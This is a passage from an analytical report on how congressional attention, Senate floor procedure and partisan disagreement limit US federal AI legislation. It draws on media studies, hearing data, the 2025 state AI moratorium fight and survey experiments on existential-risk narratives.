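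This is the best-identified evidence of crowding out, but declaring a disaster is quite different from making law. An ambassador or a State Department official can do it without a committee, vote or floor time, and the declaration initially released at most $50,000. The method also assumes that rival news affects officials only by displacing coverage of the disaster. If the Olympics distracted the officials themselves, the 68-point estimate overstates the effect of news coverage. Eisensee and Strömberg tested this by dropping the four politically charged Games of 1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984 and, separately, the third of observations in each year with the highest news pressure. The results held. They established a shortage of airtime, and a legislature would presumably also face a shortage of its members' time.

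*The Nonlinear Effect of Information on Political Attention* (Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues, 2017) matched 15,435 congressional hearings with 31,034 front-page *New York Times* stories from 1996 to 2006, month by month, across sixteen domestic topics. It focused on "media storms," in which coverage of a topic rises by at least 150 percent in a week, fills at least a fifth of the front page and lasts for at least a week. The study includes 61 domestic storms, among them Hurricane Katrina and the court battle over Terri Schiavo's feeding tube.

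When a topic's share of the front page over the previous three months rose by one percentage point, its share of hearings rose by 0.26 points if there had been no media storm, 0.39 points after one storm and 0.53 points after two. The same increase in coverage was therefore linked to a larger increase in hearings when there had been a storm, which fits the disproportionate responses that Jones and Baumgartner describe.

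In the same model, however, each storm also lowers a topic's predicted share of hearings by 2.4 points, apart from the effect of coverage. Hearings rise faster with coverage during a storm, but this makes up for the drop only when the topic averages more than about 18 percent of the front page over three months. The typical topic gets about 3 percent, so most storms may bring no more hearings than the same amount of steady coverage would. News also explains little of the variation in hearings, since the full model accounts for about 5 percent of the month-to-month variation within topics.

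The study also doesn't show that media storms take attention away from other topics. Walgrave and colleagues measured each topic's share of hearings, on the ground that political attention is zero-sum, so a gain for one topic has to appear as a loss for the rest. If Congress holds 100 hearings a month and a corporate scandal adds 20 more, every other topic's share falls by a sixth, even though no committee has canceled a hearing. Their model does include a measure of how far a few stories dominated the front page, and it had no significant effect. But that result is almost uninformative, because the shares of the sixteen topics add up to nearly the same total every month, so a condition that applies equally to all of them can hardly change the average. The number of hearings would be more informative than shares, and the count would have to include the topics that lost news coverage.

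### Fewer laws, more pages

Attention to one issue can crowd out others over a whole session only if the total amount of business is roughly fixed. The evidence from US statutes is mixed. According to *Congress and the Politics of Problem Solving*, Congress passed about 750 laws per two-year term in the 1940s and 1950s and about 450 in the 1990s and 2000s. Over the same period, the text it enacted grew from around 2,600 pages per term to well over 6,000. The book describes the growth in pages as more than 300 percent, but its totals imply closer to 130 percent. Pages per law rose nearly fourfold, from about 3.5 to 13.

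Congress has stretched its capacity partly by bundling, or putting many measures into one bill. A bundle needs only one debate and one final vote, so an AI provision can become law without its own floor time, especially if it is part of a must-pass bill, whose failure leaders will not accept. Legislative attention has become scarcer if measured by the number of laws, but has more than doubled if measured by pages.

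Neither count measures attention directly. Drafters may write longer laws because programs have become more complicated, or because they want to leave agencies less discretion. And if floor time stayed about the same while pages more than doubled, each page received, on average, less than half as much debate. Bundling would then have raised output by reducing the attention each part received.

*The Issue Dynamics of Congressional Capacity* (Lewallen, Theriault and Jones, 2020) describes two bills that Congress did not examine carefully. In 2017, Republican majorities moved a major revision of the tax code through Congress in five weeks. The Senate Finance Committee had held hearings on tax reform in earlier years, but nobody held one on this bill, and senators approved a text with handwritten changes in the margins. Two years earlier, the Senate had taken up a bill against human trafficking.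 The bill had included a limit on abortion funding since its introduction two months before, but Democrats noticed it only as the debate was about to start. Eight supporters of the bill had appeared at the Judiciary Committee's hearing, but none discussed its details. The Senate eventually passed the bill 99 to 0, but the fight delayed a vote on Loretta Lynch's nomination as attorney general.

The Lynch delay clearly shows one subject taking floor time from another. The chamber agreed on trafficking, but a dispute over one clause used up the time. Reading the bill more closely in committee would have taken a few staff hours. An AI bill with a contested provision buried in its definitions could be delayed in the same way, and could hold up whatever was scheduled after it.

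Output also varies too much from one Congress to the next for the total to be a simple fixed quantity. *Congress and the Politics of Problem Solving* notes that observers called the Congress of 2009–10 both dysfunctional and one of the most productive in generations. It had the same number of days as its predecessors, but Democrats held large majorities in both chambers, so greater agreement probably explains its record better than extra time does.

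### Committees and staff

Lewallen and colleagues found that committees gathered less and less information over the four decades to 2010, even though committees work in parallel and so ought to be the easiest place to add attention. They sorted roughly 22,000 hearings by purpose, more than a third of all those held in the period. The average number of witnesses per hearing fell for 16 of the 19 issues they analyzed. For 12 of the 19, the share of hearings that dealt with proposed solutions also fell. Hearings on five issues, including health and trade, became more one-sided.

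Science and technology hearings followed an unusual pattern. The number of witnesses held steady at about eight, and the share of hearings with a range of opinion or neutral analysis rose by about 2 percentage points with each Congress. But the share devoted to proposed solutions fell by about 4 points with each Congress, the steepest drop of any issue. That estimate is rough because the sample contains only 309 science hearings, or about fifteen per Congress. A technology committee that followed this trend would hear a range of opinion or neutral analysis on AI but rarely examine a bill.

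Lewallen and colleagues acknowledge that fewer hearings on solutions may simply mean that Congress wants to spend more time on emerging problems and oversight, but they are concerned about what happens when committees stop studying proposals. Members who have learned little about a bill from a committee turn to their party leaders to learn what it does. That moves work from committees, which can handle many subjects at once, to a few leaders who handle them one at a time, so weak committees make leaders' attention scarcer. Relying on leaders also encourages members to vote by party, which looks like disagreement from the outside.

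Congress could also increase its supply of attention by expanding its staff. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) describes members' personal staffs as small, not growing, and able to cover only a few issues in depth. Committee staff know more, but they are stretched thin and cannot match agency specialists, who have both expertise and far more time for each problem. Turnover makes this worse. Lewallen and colleagues note that Congress loses institutional memory when members and staff leave. That loss is likely to be especially harmful on AI, where aides must keep relearning the subject as the technology changes.

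If Congress spends more on staff for AI, it would probably get more from a few people who stay for several years than from a larger number of short-term aides, since each new aide would have to learn the subject from the beginning.

### AI tools on both sides of the desk

AI might also increase the amount of attention Congress can give. Caputo proposes a system that would hold the record behind every major federal rule and answer questions in ordinary language. A congressional aide could ask which assumptions drive a cost estimate, which alternatives the agency considered, or whether the benefits would still exceed the costs under a different discount rate (the rate at which an analysis reduces the value of future gains and losses). The system could learn each member's interests and flag relevant rules. Congress's support offices, such as the Government Accountability Office, could run it.

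Caputo calls this an attention multiplier but acknowledges that AI cannot end Congress's scarcity of attention or its political dysfunctions, and cannot make legislators supervise an agency they would rather blame for unpopular decisions. The article proposes a design but reports no trial results, and it concerns the oversight of agencies, not the writing of statutes. Still, much of an aide's work on a bill also involves reading long technical documents, so some of the savings should carry over.

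Simon's test applies to these tools as it does to human staff. A system that turns a 5,000-page record into a two-page answer reduces the demand on Congress's attention, but one that sends each office forty alerts a week may add to it, even if the alerts are accurate.

AI also makes it easier to write to the government. Caputo reports that AI-generated comments are already flooding agencies' public consultations on proposed rules. Agencies already had trouble with the volume. A recent revision of the US standard for fine-particle air pollution took three years to change one number, and the agency had to process 700,000 comments and publish a 200-page explanation. Congress has no comparable duty to respond, so a congressional office can ignore a flood of letters, but it may then miss one from an engineer who has found a mistake in a bill.

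Bills could multiply too, since a tool that produces plausible statutory text in minutes removes a good part of the work of introducing one.

Whether staff end up ahead depends on whether their capacity to read submissions grows faster than the number they receive. Suppose an aide has 40 hours a week for submissions on AI policy, and each takes two hours to read and check. The office receives 30 a week and the aide gets through 20, or two-thirds. A tool then cuts the time to half an hour, so the aide can handle 80. If submissions have also become easier to write and 150 now arrive each week, the aide covers only 53 percent. The aide reads four times as many submissions as before but misses 70 a week instead of 10.

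Much of the extra volume would be repetitive, which would make it easier to handle. Caputo suggests grouping comments by the objection they raise and counting form letters as a sign of public interest, but not as separate pieces of evidence. Congressional offices could do the same. Software would have more trouble with other problems. Organizations with money can afford better systems than ordinary citizens can, and a large AI developer can presumably afford better ones than a subcommittee. Agencies might also build tools that present their own proposals too favorably.

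None of this adds floor time, so it would mainly improve the quality of AI legislation, with fewer unnoticed clauses and better definitions. That could shorten some debates. The Senate would have finished the trafficking bill much faster if somebody had flagged the abortion clause in January.

### Present harms and existential risk

AI issues can also compete with each other for attention. Critics have argued since at least 2023 that talk of existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They preregistered the experiments,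 publishing their hypotheses before collecting the data.

Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductory texts, on AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years and how large their impact would be. If existential-risk headlines distract people from immediate harms, their readers should have rated those harms lower. The table shows how much those ratings changed.

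| Experiment | Participants | Capability (1–5) | Likelihood (1–10) | Impact (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | +0.18 | not measured | not measured |
| May 2024 | 3,000 in the US and UK | not measured | +0.36 | −0.42 |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | +0.12 | +0.07 | +0.11 |

After correction for the number of hypotheses tested, only the first figure, +0.18, is clearly different from zero, and it is in the opposite direction from distraction. The only result that supports the critics, −0.42, narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051), and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The existential-risk headlines did make people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. But participants in every group of the June experiment rated immediate harms above existential ones, both in how likely they were and in how capable AI was of causing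 them.

This is good evidence that a reader who worries more about one AI risk does not worry less about another. It is much weaker evidence about legislatures, mainly because a participant can give every risk a 9, while a committee chair with one free hearing date has to choose. Ratings like these might show no sign of crowding out in Congress even if it were severe. Some of the experiments also asked participants to rank outcomes, which forces a choice, but the published test of distraction uses the ratings.

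The experiments also measured only the effect of a few minutes' reading, while the critics are worried about months of coverage. By February 2024 most participants had probably seen warnings about extinction, since hundreds of AI researchers and executives had signed a widely reported statement on the subject in May 2023. If that coverage had already shifted people's priorities, it would have done so in the control group too, and comparing the groups would not reveal the shift.

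Talk of catastrophe could reach lawmakers through public worry, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments make distraction by that route less plausible. It could also reach them through lobbyists, expert witnesses, foundation grants and the few aides who know the subject. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, accepting the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but treating institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention as open questions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

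The critics' argument depends on several causal steps, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each of them. In one version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which then divert effort from current harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. It also doubts that more investment would necessarily distract from current harms. These are fair objections to the argument as critics usually state it, though they show only that the causal chain is unproven, not that it is false.

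Concern about one risk may even increase attention to others. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues this in general terms, and the disaster study offers a little evidence for it. Eisensee and Strömberg looked for "disaster fatigue" but found that a disaster was about 7 percent more likely to make the news if the networks had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. An extinction warning might similarly make an editor or committee chair more interested in a story about biased hiring software.

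Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the two concerns need separate slots. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the organizers gave three of the four roundtables on risk to misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and one to harms to society. This may have been a deliberate division of labor, since the government said that existing processes were better suited to problems such as bias, but the summit also had a limited number of sessions. Sections can always be added to an executive order, and President Biden's order on AI, issued two days before the summit opened, covered fraud, bias, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities.

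In a legislature, the two concerns compete for limited hearing dates and the time of knowledgeable aides, at least until Congress hires more aides. But a statute, like the executive order, can address both. One bill could cover companion chatbots for teenagers and the theft of model weights in a single slot on the floor, though it would have to overcome opposition to both parts.

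## How does the US Congress ration its time?

By the time a new session of Congress opens, other business has already claimed much of the time that an AI bill would need. Senators "exercise little discretion over the scheduling of items for debate," the political scientist Jack Walker wrote in *Setting the Agenda in the U.S. Senate* (1977). He placed the Senate's work on a spectrum from required to chosen. Annual spending bills and programs whose legal authority is about to expire are at the required end. Problems that recur irregularly are next, followed by crises such as a terrorist attack or a large oil spill. Problems that senators choose for themselves are last, and they are a much smaller group.

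Scott Adler and John Wilkerson adapted this spectrum in *Congress and the Politics of Problem Solving*. They call business that Congress cannot easily put off compulsory and everything else discretionary. The main difference is what happens if Congress does nothing. Adler and Wilkerson (2013) explain in *Agenda Scarcity, Problem Solving, and Temporary Legislation* that a permanent law stays in force when Congress ignores it, but a temporary law lapses and leaves no policy. Ignoring a bill on testing AI models leaves the law unchanged, while ignoring an expiring surveillance law means that intelligence agencies lose a power on a date known years in advance.

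A Senate committee staffer told Kingdon, "Nine out of ten times, we're occupied with expiring legislation." Adler and Wilkerson (2013) use the remark to introduce their analysis in *Problem Solving and Policy Focal Points*. The fraction is only one person's impression, but their data fit the remark, since compulsory issues make up a growing share of the agenda as bills move from introduction toward passage.

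Public pressure can force Congress to take up an issue even when no law is about to expire. In 2003 a Republican Congress and president greatly expanded Medicare, the federal health program for older people, although this was not an obvious Republican priority. Pollsters had told party leaders that rising prescription drug prices could hurt them at the next election. Enough public anger about AI could have the same effect, although nobody can plan when that would happen.

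### Cloture and its thirty hours

The Senate has no general limit on debate, and a simple majority has no motion to end debate and bring a bill to a vote. Opponents can therefore filibuster a bill, using long speeches or other delays to keep it from reaching a vote. Supporters can respond with cloture, a vote to limit further debate. Sixteen senators sign a motion, the Senate votes on it two session days later, and if three-fifths of all senators (normally 60) agree, the Senate can spend at most 30 more hours on the question. Opponents can filibuster most bills twice, first on the motion to take up the bill and then on the bill itself.

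The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* gives a timeline for passing a bill, assuming that the Senate meets for eight hours every weekday and that opponents use all the time the rules allow. The majority leader moves to take up the bill on a Monday, and the Senate votes for cloture on Wednesday. The 30 hours of consideration allowed after cloture run until the following Monday, when the Senate agrees to take up the bill and the process starts again on the bill itself. The vote on passage comes on the eleventh day of session, 15 calendar days after the start.

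That is the delay for a bill with at least 60 supporters at every step. It can be longer if a committee has rewritten the bill so heavily that the new text needs its own cloture vote. While a question is under cloture, the Senate can turn to other business only if every senator agrees, so a fight over one bill can hold up bills that nobody opposes.

Opponents don't always use all their time. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *House Calendars, Final* lists the dates the Senate considered each bill in 2025. A bill on detaining immigrants charged with theft took six days in January and passed 64 to 35. A bill on fentanyl took four days in March and passed 84 to 16.

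The threat of a filibuster matters more often than the filibuster itself. A senator can place a hold, an informal notice that they intend to object if the leader calls up a bill. Leaders don't have to honor holds, but they usually do, since ignoring one may start a fight that takes a week or two.

This is the route for an AI bill with serious opponents, such as one that makes developers liable for harm or requires a license to train frontier models. Its sponsors need 60 votes and a majority leader who will give them the time.

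### Passing a bill in minutes

The Senate can skip almost all of this by unanimous consent. If no senator objects, a bill can pass in a few minutes without a recorded vote. Party staff check with every office beforehand, which can be slow. In the summer of 2025, senators needed more than a week to reach an agreement on three of the twelve annual spending bills (The Washington Times, 2025).

A single senator can block a unanimous consent request by objecting, without having to win a vote or hold the floor. The Senate's rules require unanimous consent to combine regular spending bills, and in December 2025 Republican leaders wanted to start on such a package before Christmas. According to Roll Call's *Congress leaves for Christmas, closes the books on 2025* (2025), talks went on all day. But the White House had just announced plans to break up a climate research center in Boulder, and Colorado's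 two Democratic senators promised to "pull every lever available" to defend it. The Senate went home without an agreement.

The House has a similar shortcut for bills with broad support, called suspension of the rules. It allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments, and passage requires two-thirds of those voting. The Congressional Research Service's *Suspension of the Rules* (2025) reports that the House used it for 681 of the 1,032 measures that reached the floor in 2023 and 2024. These measures took about 12 minutes each on average, or roughly 136 hours in total over the two years. By comparison, the House was in session for 582 hours in 2025 alone.

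These routes suit AI measures that are narrow or hard to oppose in public, such as research programs, technical standards and reports to Congress. In 2023 and 2024, every measure from the House science committee that reached the floor did so under suspension. A bill that imposes obligations can also pass this way if no one defends the conduct it targets. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which makes online platforms remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, passed the Senate without a recorded vote four weeks after its introduction. The House then passed it under suspension, 409 to 2.

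However, many bills that pass the House quickly never pass the Senate. The House voted on 545 of its own bills under suspension in 2023 and 2024, and the Senate passed only 172 of them. Most of the rest had the support of two-thirds of the House, so party conflict is not an obvious explanation. A more likely one is that time is so scarce that even slight disagreement can stop a bill. A single senator's objection blocks quick passage, and no majority leader will spend up to eleven days on a minor bill to overcome it.

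### Contested bills in the House

A contested bill can pass the House much more easily than the Senate. The majority party can bring it up under a special rule, a resolution from the Committee on Rules that sets the terms for debating and amending it. The House adopts the rule and then takes up the bill, as the Congressional Research Service's *Considering Legislation on the House Floor* explains. Debate under a rule usually lasts an hour, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus Center's *Suspensions in the 2nd Session of the 117th Congress*. The bill needs only a simple majority, so the House could pass a disputed bill on AI liability in an afternoon.

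Whether a bill gets a vote in the House depends on the majority's leaders. Members can bypass them with a discharge petition, which forces a vote if a majority of the House signs it. One such petition, on health insurance tax credits, got its last signatures the week before Christmas 2025. The House usually has time to vote on a bill, so if an AI bill never comes up there, it is probably because the leaders oppose it, doubt that it has the votes, or see no point in passing a bill that will stall in the Senate.

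### Riding on a bill that has to move

Budget reconciliation is a special procedure for bills on taxes, spending and the debt limit. The Senate can debate a reconciliation bill for at most 20 hours before a long run of amendment votes, and can pass it by simple majority. Majorities have come to rely on it. NOTUS's *Fewer Debates and Laws, More Nominees* counts twelve of these bills since 2001, two of them in 2026. One of the 2026 bills funded the Department of Homeland Security after the parties' talks on an ordinary spending bill collapsed.

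The Byrd rule limits reconciliation by letting senators strike out anything extraneous to the budget unless 60 of them vote to keep it. In 2025 the House put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a reconciliation bill. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, describe the resulting dispute. Opponents argued that the moratorium restricted the states and affected the federal budget only incidentally, if at all. Supporters pointed to the $500 million in AI spending attached to it and to the tax revenue that a uniform national market might produce. The Senate removed the moratorium before passing the bill. Money for a federal testing institute or a tax credit for chip factories would fit the procedure easily. A duty on companies to test their models probably would not, because its main purpose has nothing to do with the budget.

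The other common vehicle is the annual defense authorization act, which sets military policy. It is a must-pass bill, so an AI provision inside it needs almost no floor time of its own.

Sponsors face other obstacles, though. The leaders of the armed services committees write most of the text, and they have good reason to drop a provision that could cost the bill votes. Sponsors can try to add one on the floor, but after cloture the Senate considers only amendments that are germane to the bill. According to the Congressional Research Service, when a senator offers an unrelated bill as an amendment, opponents move for cloture and keep talking until the cloture vote. If cloture succeeds, the amendment falls without anyone having to vote against it. A rule on how the Pentagon buys AI systems or how contractors protect model weights would be germane. Rules for companion chatbots probably would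 not be, though negotiators could still add them to the final text.

### How many contested bills fit in a year

The Senate was in session for 1,265 hours over 202 days in 2025, according to the Congressional Record's *Interim Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026). Hours are the better measure because the day count includes pro forma sessions, which usually last a few minutes and do no business. The count rose from 124 days at the end of July (Congressional Record, *Resume of Congressional Activity*, 2025) to 134 at the end of August (Congressional Record, *Résumé of Congressional Activity*, 2025), but those ten days added only about 24 hours. The schedule posted by the Senate Periodical Press Gallery (2025) listed eight pro forma sessions that August. The year's 1,265 hours equal 158 eight-hour working days.

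Nominations take the largest share. C-SPAN (2025), the public affairs network, found that cloture votes and votes on nominations made up 58 percent of Senate votes in 2025. Some of those cloture votes concerned bills, and votes are only a rough guide to time, so the estimate below gives nominations half the hours. It also assumes that leaders combine the twelve spending bills into three packages, and that opponents use the full 30 hours at both stages, or 60 hours per package. The defense bill also gets 60 hours, plus 30 for the final text that the two chambers negotiate.

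| Use of Senate time | Hours | Eight-hour days |
|---|---|---|
| Total in session, 2025 | 1,265 | 158 |
| Nominations | −633 | −79 |
| Spending bills | −180 | −23 |
| Defense bill | −90 | −11 |
| Left for everything else | 362 | 45 |

In 45 days, the Senate has time for six contested bills if it fills the wait before each cloture vote with other work, so that each bill uses only its 60 hours. If it cannot, each bill takes the full eleven days and there is time for only four. AI bills have to compete for that time with bills on immigration, housing, energy and every other discretionary subject. In a year with a reconciliation bill, such as 2025, the Senate has time for fewer contested bills.

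The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. If nominations took 58 percent of the time, about four bills would fit even at 60 hours each, and if they took 30 percent, ten would. If every contested bill took as little time as the immigration and fentanyl bills, between seven and eleven would fit. The Senate passed 143 bills in 2025, far more than any of these estimates, so most must have passed by consent or after very little debate.

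A bill can have 60 supporters in the Senate and still not get a vote because the Senate is short of time. Adler and Wilkerson criticize Krehbiel's theory of pivotal politics for treating the Senate as if it had time for every change that enough of its members wanted.

### Does freeing time produce more laws?

Nominations used to take up less of the calendar. The Partnership for Public Service's *The broken Senate confirmation process is eating up precious floor time* compares the first two years of six presidencies. Nominations made up at most 14 percent of recorded votes under each of the four presidents from George H. W. Bush to Obama, but 54 percent under Trump and 58 percent under Biden. Votes on legislation fell from about 90 percent to 45 percent under Trump and 40 percent under Biden. A change in 2013 let a simple majority end debate on most nominations, so the minority could no longer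 block those nominees, but it could still make the Senate spend time on each one.

Republicans changed the procedure again in September 2025. The Senate can now confirm a long list of executive nominees together, by simple majority, with at most two rounds of cloture for the whole list. Judges and cabinet secretaries still need separate votes. The Congressional Research Service's *Consideration of Nominations En Bloc* (2025) sets out the steps and estimates that a package could take ten days or more, whether it contains dozens of names or hundreds. In December the Senate confirmed 97 nominees in a single vote. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *Fewer nominees, easier confirmations*, the new procedure had sharply reduced the floor time spent on nominations by early 2026.

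The Senate seems to have used at least some of the floor time it saved to meet less, which suggests that floor time is not the main obstacle to lawmaking. It had been in session for 859 hours by the end of July 2025 but only 612 by the same date in 2026, a drop of 29 percent, according to the Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026). The comparison is imperfect, because 2026 was an election year and the long debate over the reconciliation bill fell in the first half of 2025. Still, a Senate eager to pass a backlog of bills would probably not have cut its hours that much. Gregory Koger, a political scientist who studies the filibuster, told NOTUS that the change was "mostly so they can approve more nominations." He blames polarization for the lack of legislation. Senator Dick Durbin, the second-ranking Democrat, puts more weight on time and says that senators spend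 most of theirs talking about nominations.

### The back of the line

An AI bill is at a disadvantage in this competition because no date forces Congress to take it up, so Congress can always put it off until after the next deadline. *Congress' Remaining 2026 To-Do List* (Adair, Bedell and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's July guide to the rest of the session, organizes much of the list around two deadlines, September 30 and December 31.

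Senior congressional staff appear to think similarly. In Punchbowl News' spring survey, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), they rated the chances of several measures passing before the end of the Congress. Ninety-five percent expected a bill reopening the Department of Homeland Security to pass, and 94 percent expected the renewal of a foreign surveillance law. Only 60 percent expected a bill making it easier to build homes to pass, and it was the least compulsory of the measures. Staff may also have rated housing lower because they expected more disagreement about it.

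The best-known historical evidence comes from Adler and Wilkerson, who found that expiring programs are the best predictor of when large policy changes happen. In a university news release, *Congress works better than many think, new research shows* (2012), they add that Congress has had less success with subjects that have no renewal schedule, such as immigration and energy. But immigration is also among the most divisive subjects in American politics, so the comparison can't show how much of the failure comes from the missing deadline. Some legislators write expiry dates into new laws partly to guarantee them a later place on the agenda, but that doesn't help a subject that has no law yet.

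Floor time also becomes scarcer as a Congress goes on. Few bills are ready for the floor in the first months, so a long fight then delays little else. Toward the end of the second year, each day the Senate spends on one bill can keep others from passing, because unfinished bills die when the Congress ends. An AI bill that needs a year of committee work therefore tends to be ready when floor time is scarcest. The immigration bill of January 2025 avoided this problem by going straight onto the Senate's calendar without committee review. That would be risky for an AI bill, because committee work is the main chance to catch a badly drafted definition.

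A majority leader who moves an AI bill forward could lose two weeks of floor time, and more if the bill fails. The debate might reveal a split in the leader's own party. At a Brookings (2025) event, the Congress scholar Molly Reynolds cited research by James Curry and Frances Lee, who found that divisions within the majority party stop it from enacting its agenda as often as divisions between the parties do. Preemption of state AI laws could easily cause such a split, because it sets members who want one national rule against members who defend their states' powers.

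Passing a law can earn members of Congress credit with voters. Adler and Wilkerson found that approval of Congress affects how incumbents do in elections. When one party controls both Congress and the presidency, that approval helps or hurts only that party's incumbents, so the minority has little reason to help pass a popular AI law. When control is divided, voters hold incumbents of both parties responsible, and a shared success is worth more to each side.

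Senate leaders are blamed immediately for missing a deadline, but they find it hard to claim credit for preventing a harm that never happens. Majority Leader John Thune said in December 2025 that another government shutdown would be "toxic" for both parties. Leaders face no comparable penalty for ignoring AI for a week, at least until something goes wrong. A leader who likes an AI bill can also save most of the floor time it would need by asking its sponsors to cut it until no senator objects, or to find room for it in the defense bill. Both options favor narrow rules and rules with a military purpose, whether or not those rules address the most serious risks.

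## Why has Congress held so many AI hearings and passed so few AI laws?

The AI laws Congress has passed are mostly narrow, and most took routes that save floor time. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's HAI institute, counts 25 federal laws related to AI between 2016 and 2025, the most of any G20 country. The table shows six well-known AI laws from that decade.

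| Law | Year | Route | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in Government Act | 2020 | Year-end spending package | Sets up a center to help agencies use AI |
| IOGAN Act | 2020 | Expedited passage | Supports research on detecting faked images and video |
| National AI Initiative Act | 2021 | Defense authorization act | Coordinates federal AI research |
| AI Training Act | 2022 | Expedited passage | Teaches federal purchasing staff about AI |
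| Advancing American AI Act | 2022 | Defense authorization act | Governs how agencies buy and use AI |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | 2025 | Expedited passage | Makes platforms remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report |

Only the TAKE IT DOWN Act puts a general duty on private companies. The other five direct the government's research, purchasing and training. None of the six requires developers to test a model before releasing it, the sort of rule members of Congress spent much of September 2026 arguing about.

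The total of 25 understates how often Congress has legislated on AI, because Stanford HAI counts a legislative package with many AI provisions as one law. The total also gives every law equal weight, regardless of importance.

AI hearings grew much faster than AI laws. Five witnesses testified at AI-related hearings in 2017 and 18 in 2022. The number jumped to 131 in 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, and was still 102 in 2025. Members introduced well over a hundred AI bills in the 2023–24 Congress, but most died in committee.

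Congress has probably held fewer AI hearings than the witness numbers suggest. If a hearing has between four and eight witnesses, 131 witnesses means somewhere between 16 and 33 hearings. Walgrave and colleagues studied about 1,400 hearings a year for 1996 to 2006. At that pace, AI took up only one or two of every hundred hearings in its busiest year. The share would be a bit higher if Congress holds fewer hearings now, but most hearings have clearly been about other subjects.

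Industry supplied 13 percent of the witnesses at AI hearings in the Congress of 2017–18 and 37 percent in the one that began in 2025, while the government's share fell from 35 percent to 10 percent. Government officials are the witnesses who can explain how an agency would run a proposed program, so a committee that hears few of them is probably still learning about AI rather than working through the details of a bill.

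Daniel Schiff's 2024 study helps explain where congressional attention to AI comes from. Schiff compared about five million public Twitter messages with messages from members of Congress between 2017 and 2020, and found that policymakers followed public discussion of the economics of AI but not of its ethics. The data end before ChatGPT's release and cover messages rather than bills, so they are better evidence of what members notice than of what they enact.

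### What each explanation predicts

If lack of time has stopped AI laws, at least one AI bill should have had enough votes to pass and been waiting for floor time. If lack of agreement has stopped them, sponsors should be short of votes or still rewriting their text. A bill normally needs 60 senators and a majority of the House. If the president would veto it, it needs two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

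Congress could pass urgent, agreed measures in a crowded month whether the main obstacle to AI laws is a lack of time or a lack of agreement. But if the obstacle is time, the AI measures that leaders like should stall along with the disputed ones. If it is agreement, leaders should find room for the measures they like even in a crowded month.

The explanations also imply different effects from extra legislative days. A longer session or an emptier calendar should lead Congress to pass more AI laws if the main obstacle is a lack of time, but should make little difference if it is a lack of votes.

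The explanations members of Congress give for passing so few AI laws are weak evidence. Party leaders have a motive to blame a lack of time, because admitting that their party is split would offend many of its members.

The 2023–24 Congress offers the strongest case that a shortage of time kept AI bills from passing. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, hosted nine private forums on AI with executives and researchers in late 2023 and helped publish a policy roadmap the following May, but left the drafting to committees. One bill that committee members approved, on AI innovation and accountability, was sponsored by John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. It never became law. Nominations were crowding the Senate's calendar at the time, and a bipartisan bill with committee approval is the kind that would fail for lack of floor time. But this explanation is only plausible,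 because the Senate never held the vote that would have shown whether the bill had 60 supporters.

### The fight over state laws

The 2025 moratorium on state AI regulation is a much clearer case, because it was part of a reconciliation bill for which time was no longer an obstacle. The House had passed the bill, including the moratorium, by a single vote.

Senators from both parties opposed the moratorium. In a June 3 floor speech, one threatened to raise a point of order against it (Congressional Record, 2025). The senator said Congress could avoid the issue by passing a national law, but saw no Republican interest in even starting a serious discussion of one.

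The moratorium failed because Republicans disagreed among themselves. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, tried to save it through a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, whose state, Tennessee, protects musicians from AI copies of their voices. The compromise cut the ban from ten years to five and added language on child safety and on Tennessee's law. Blackburn agreed and then backed out. Cruz said the provision could otherwise have "passed easily," according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it, as Desmarais (2025) reported in *US Senate votes to stop proposal on statewide AI regulation*.

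That margin exaggerates the opposition, because senators who had supported the moratorium, including Cruz, voted to remove it once it was certain to fail. Republicans held 53 seats and could lose only three votes, so a few more defections were enough to defeat it. Blackburn notes in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* that 17 Republican governors and 37 state attorneys general had spoken out against the moratorium. More floor time would not have changed the Republican margin or this opposition.

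Supporters tried again that autumn to add the proposal to the annual defense bill, but gave up in early December 2025. President Trump then signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome, and tied some federal funding to states' willingness to avoid conflicting laws. An executive order can't override state law the way a statute can, so this one relies on lawsuits and funding conditions. It leaves states free to legislate on child safety, one of the subjects on which Cruz had offered Blackburn a concession.

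Preemption has since become part of the bargaining over any federal AI rule. Many Republicans want it in return for accepting federal duties on developers, and many Democrats will accept it only if those duties are strong. The proposals have narrowed from a ten-year ban with no federal standard in 2025 to a three-year ban with one in 2026. Negotiation can evidently bring the two sides closer, but the narrower version still lacked enough support by the time the subject became urgent.

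### September 2026

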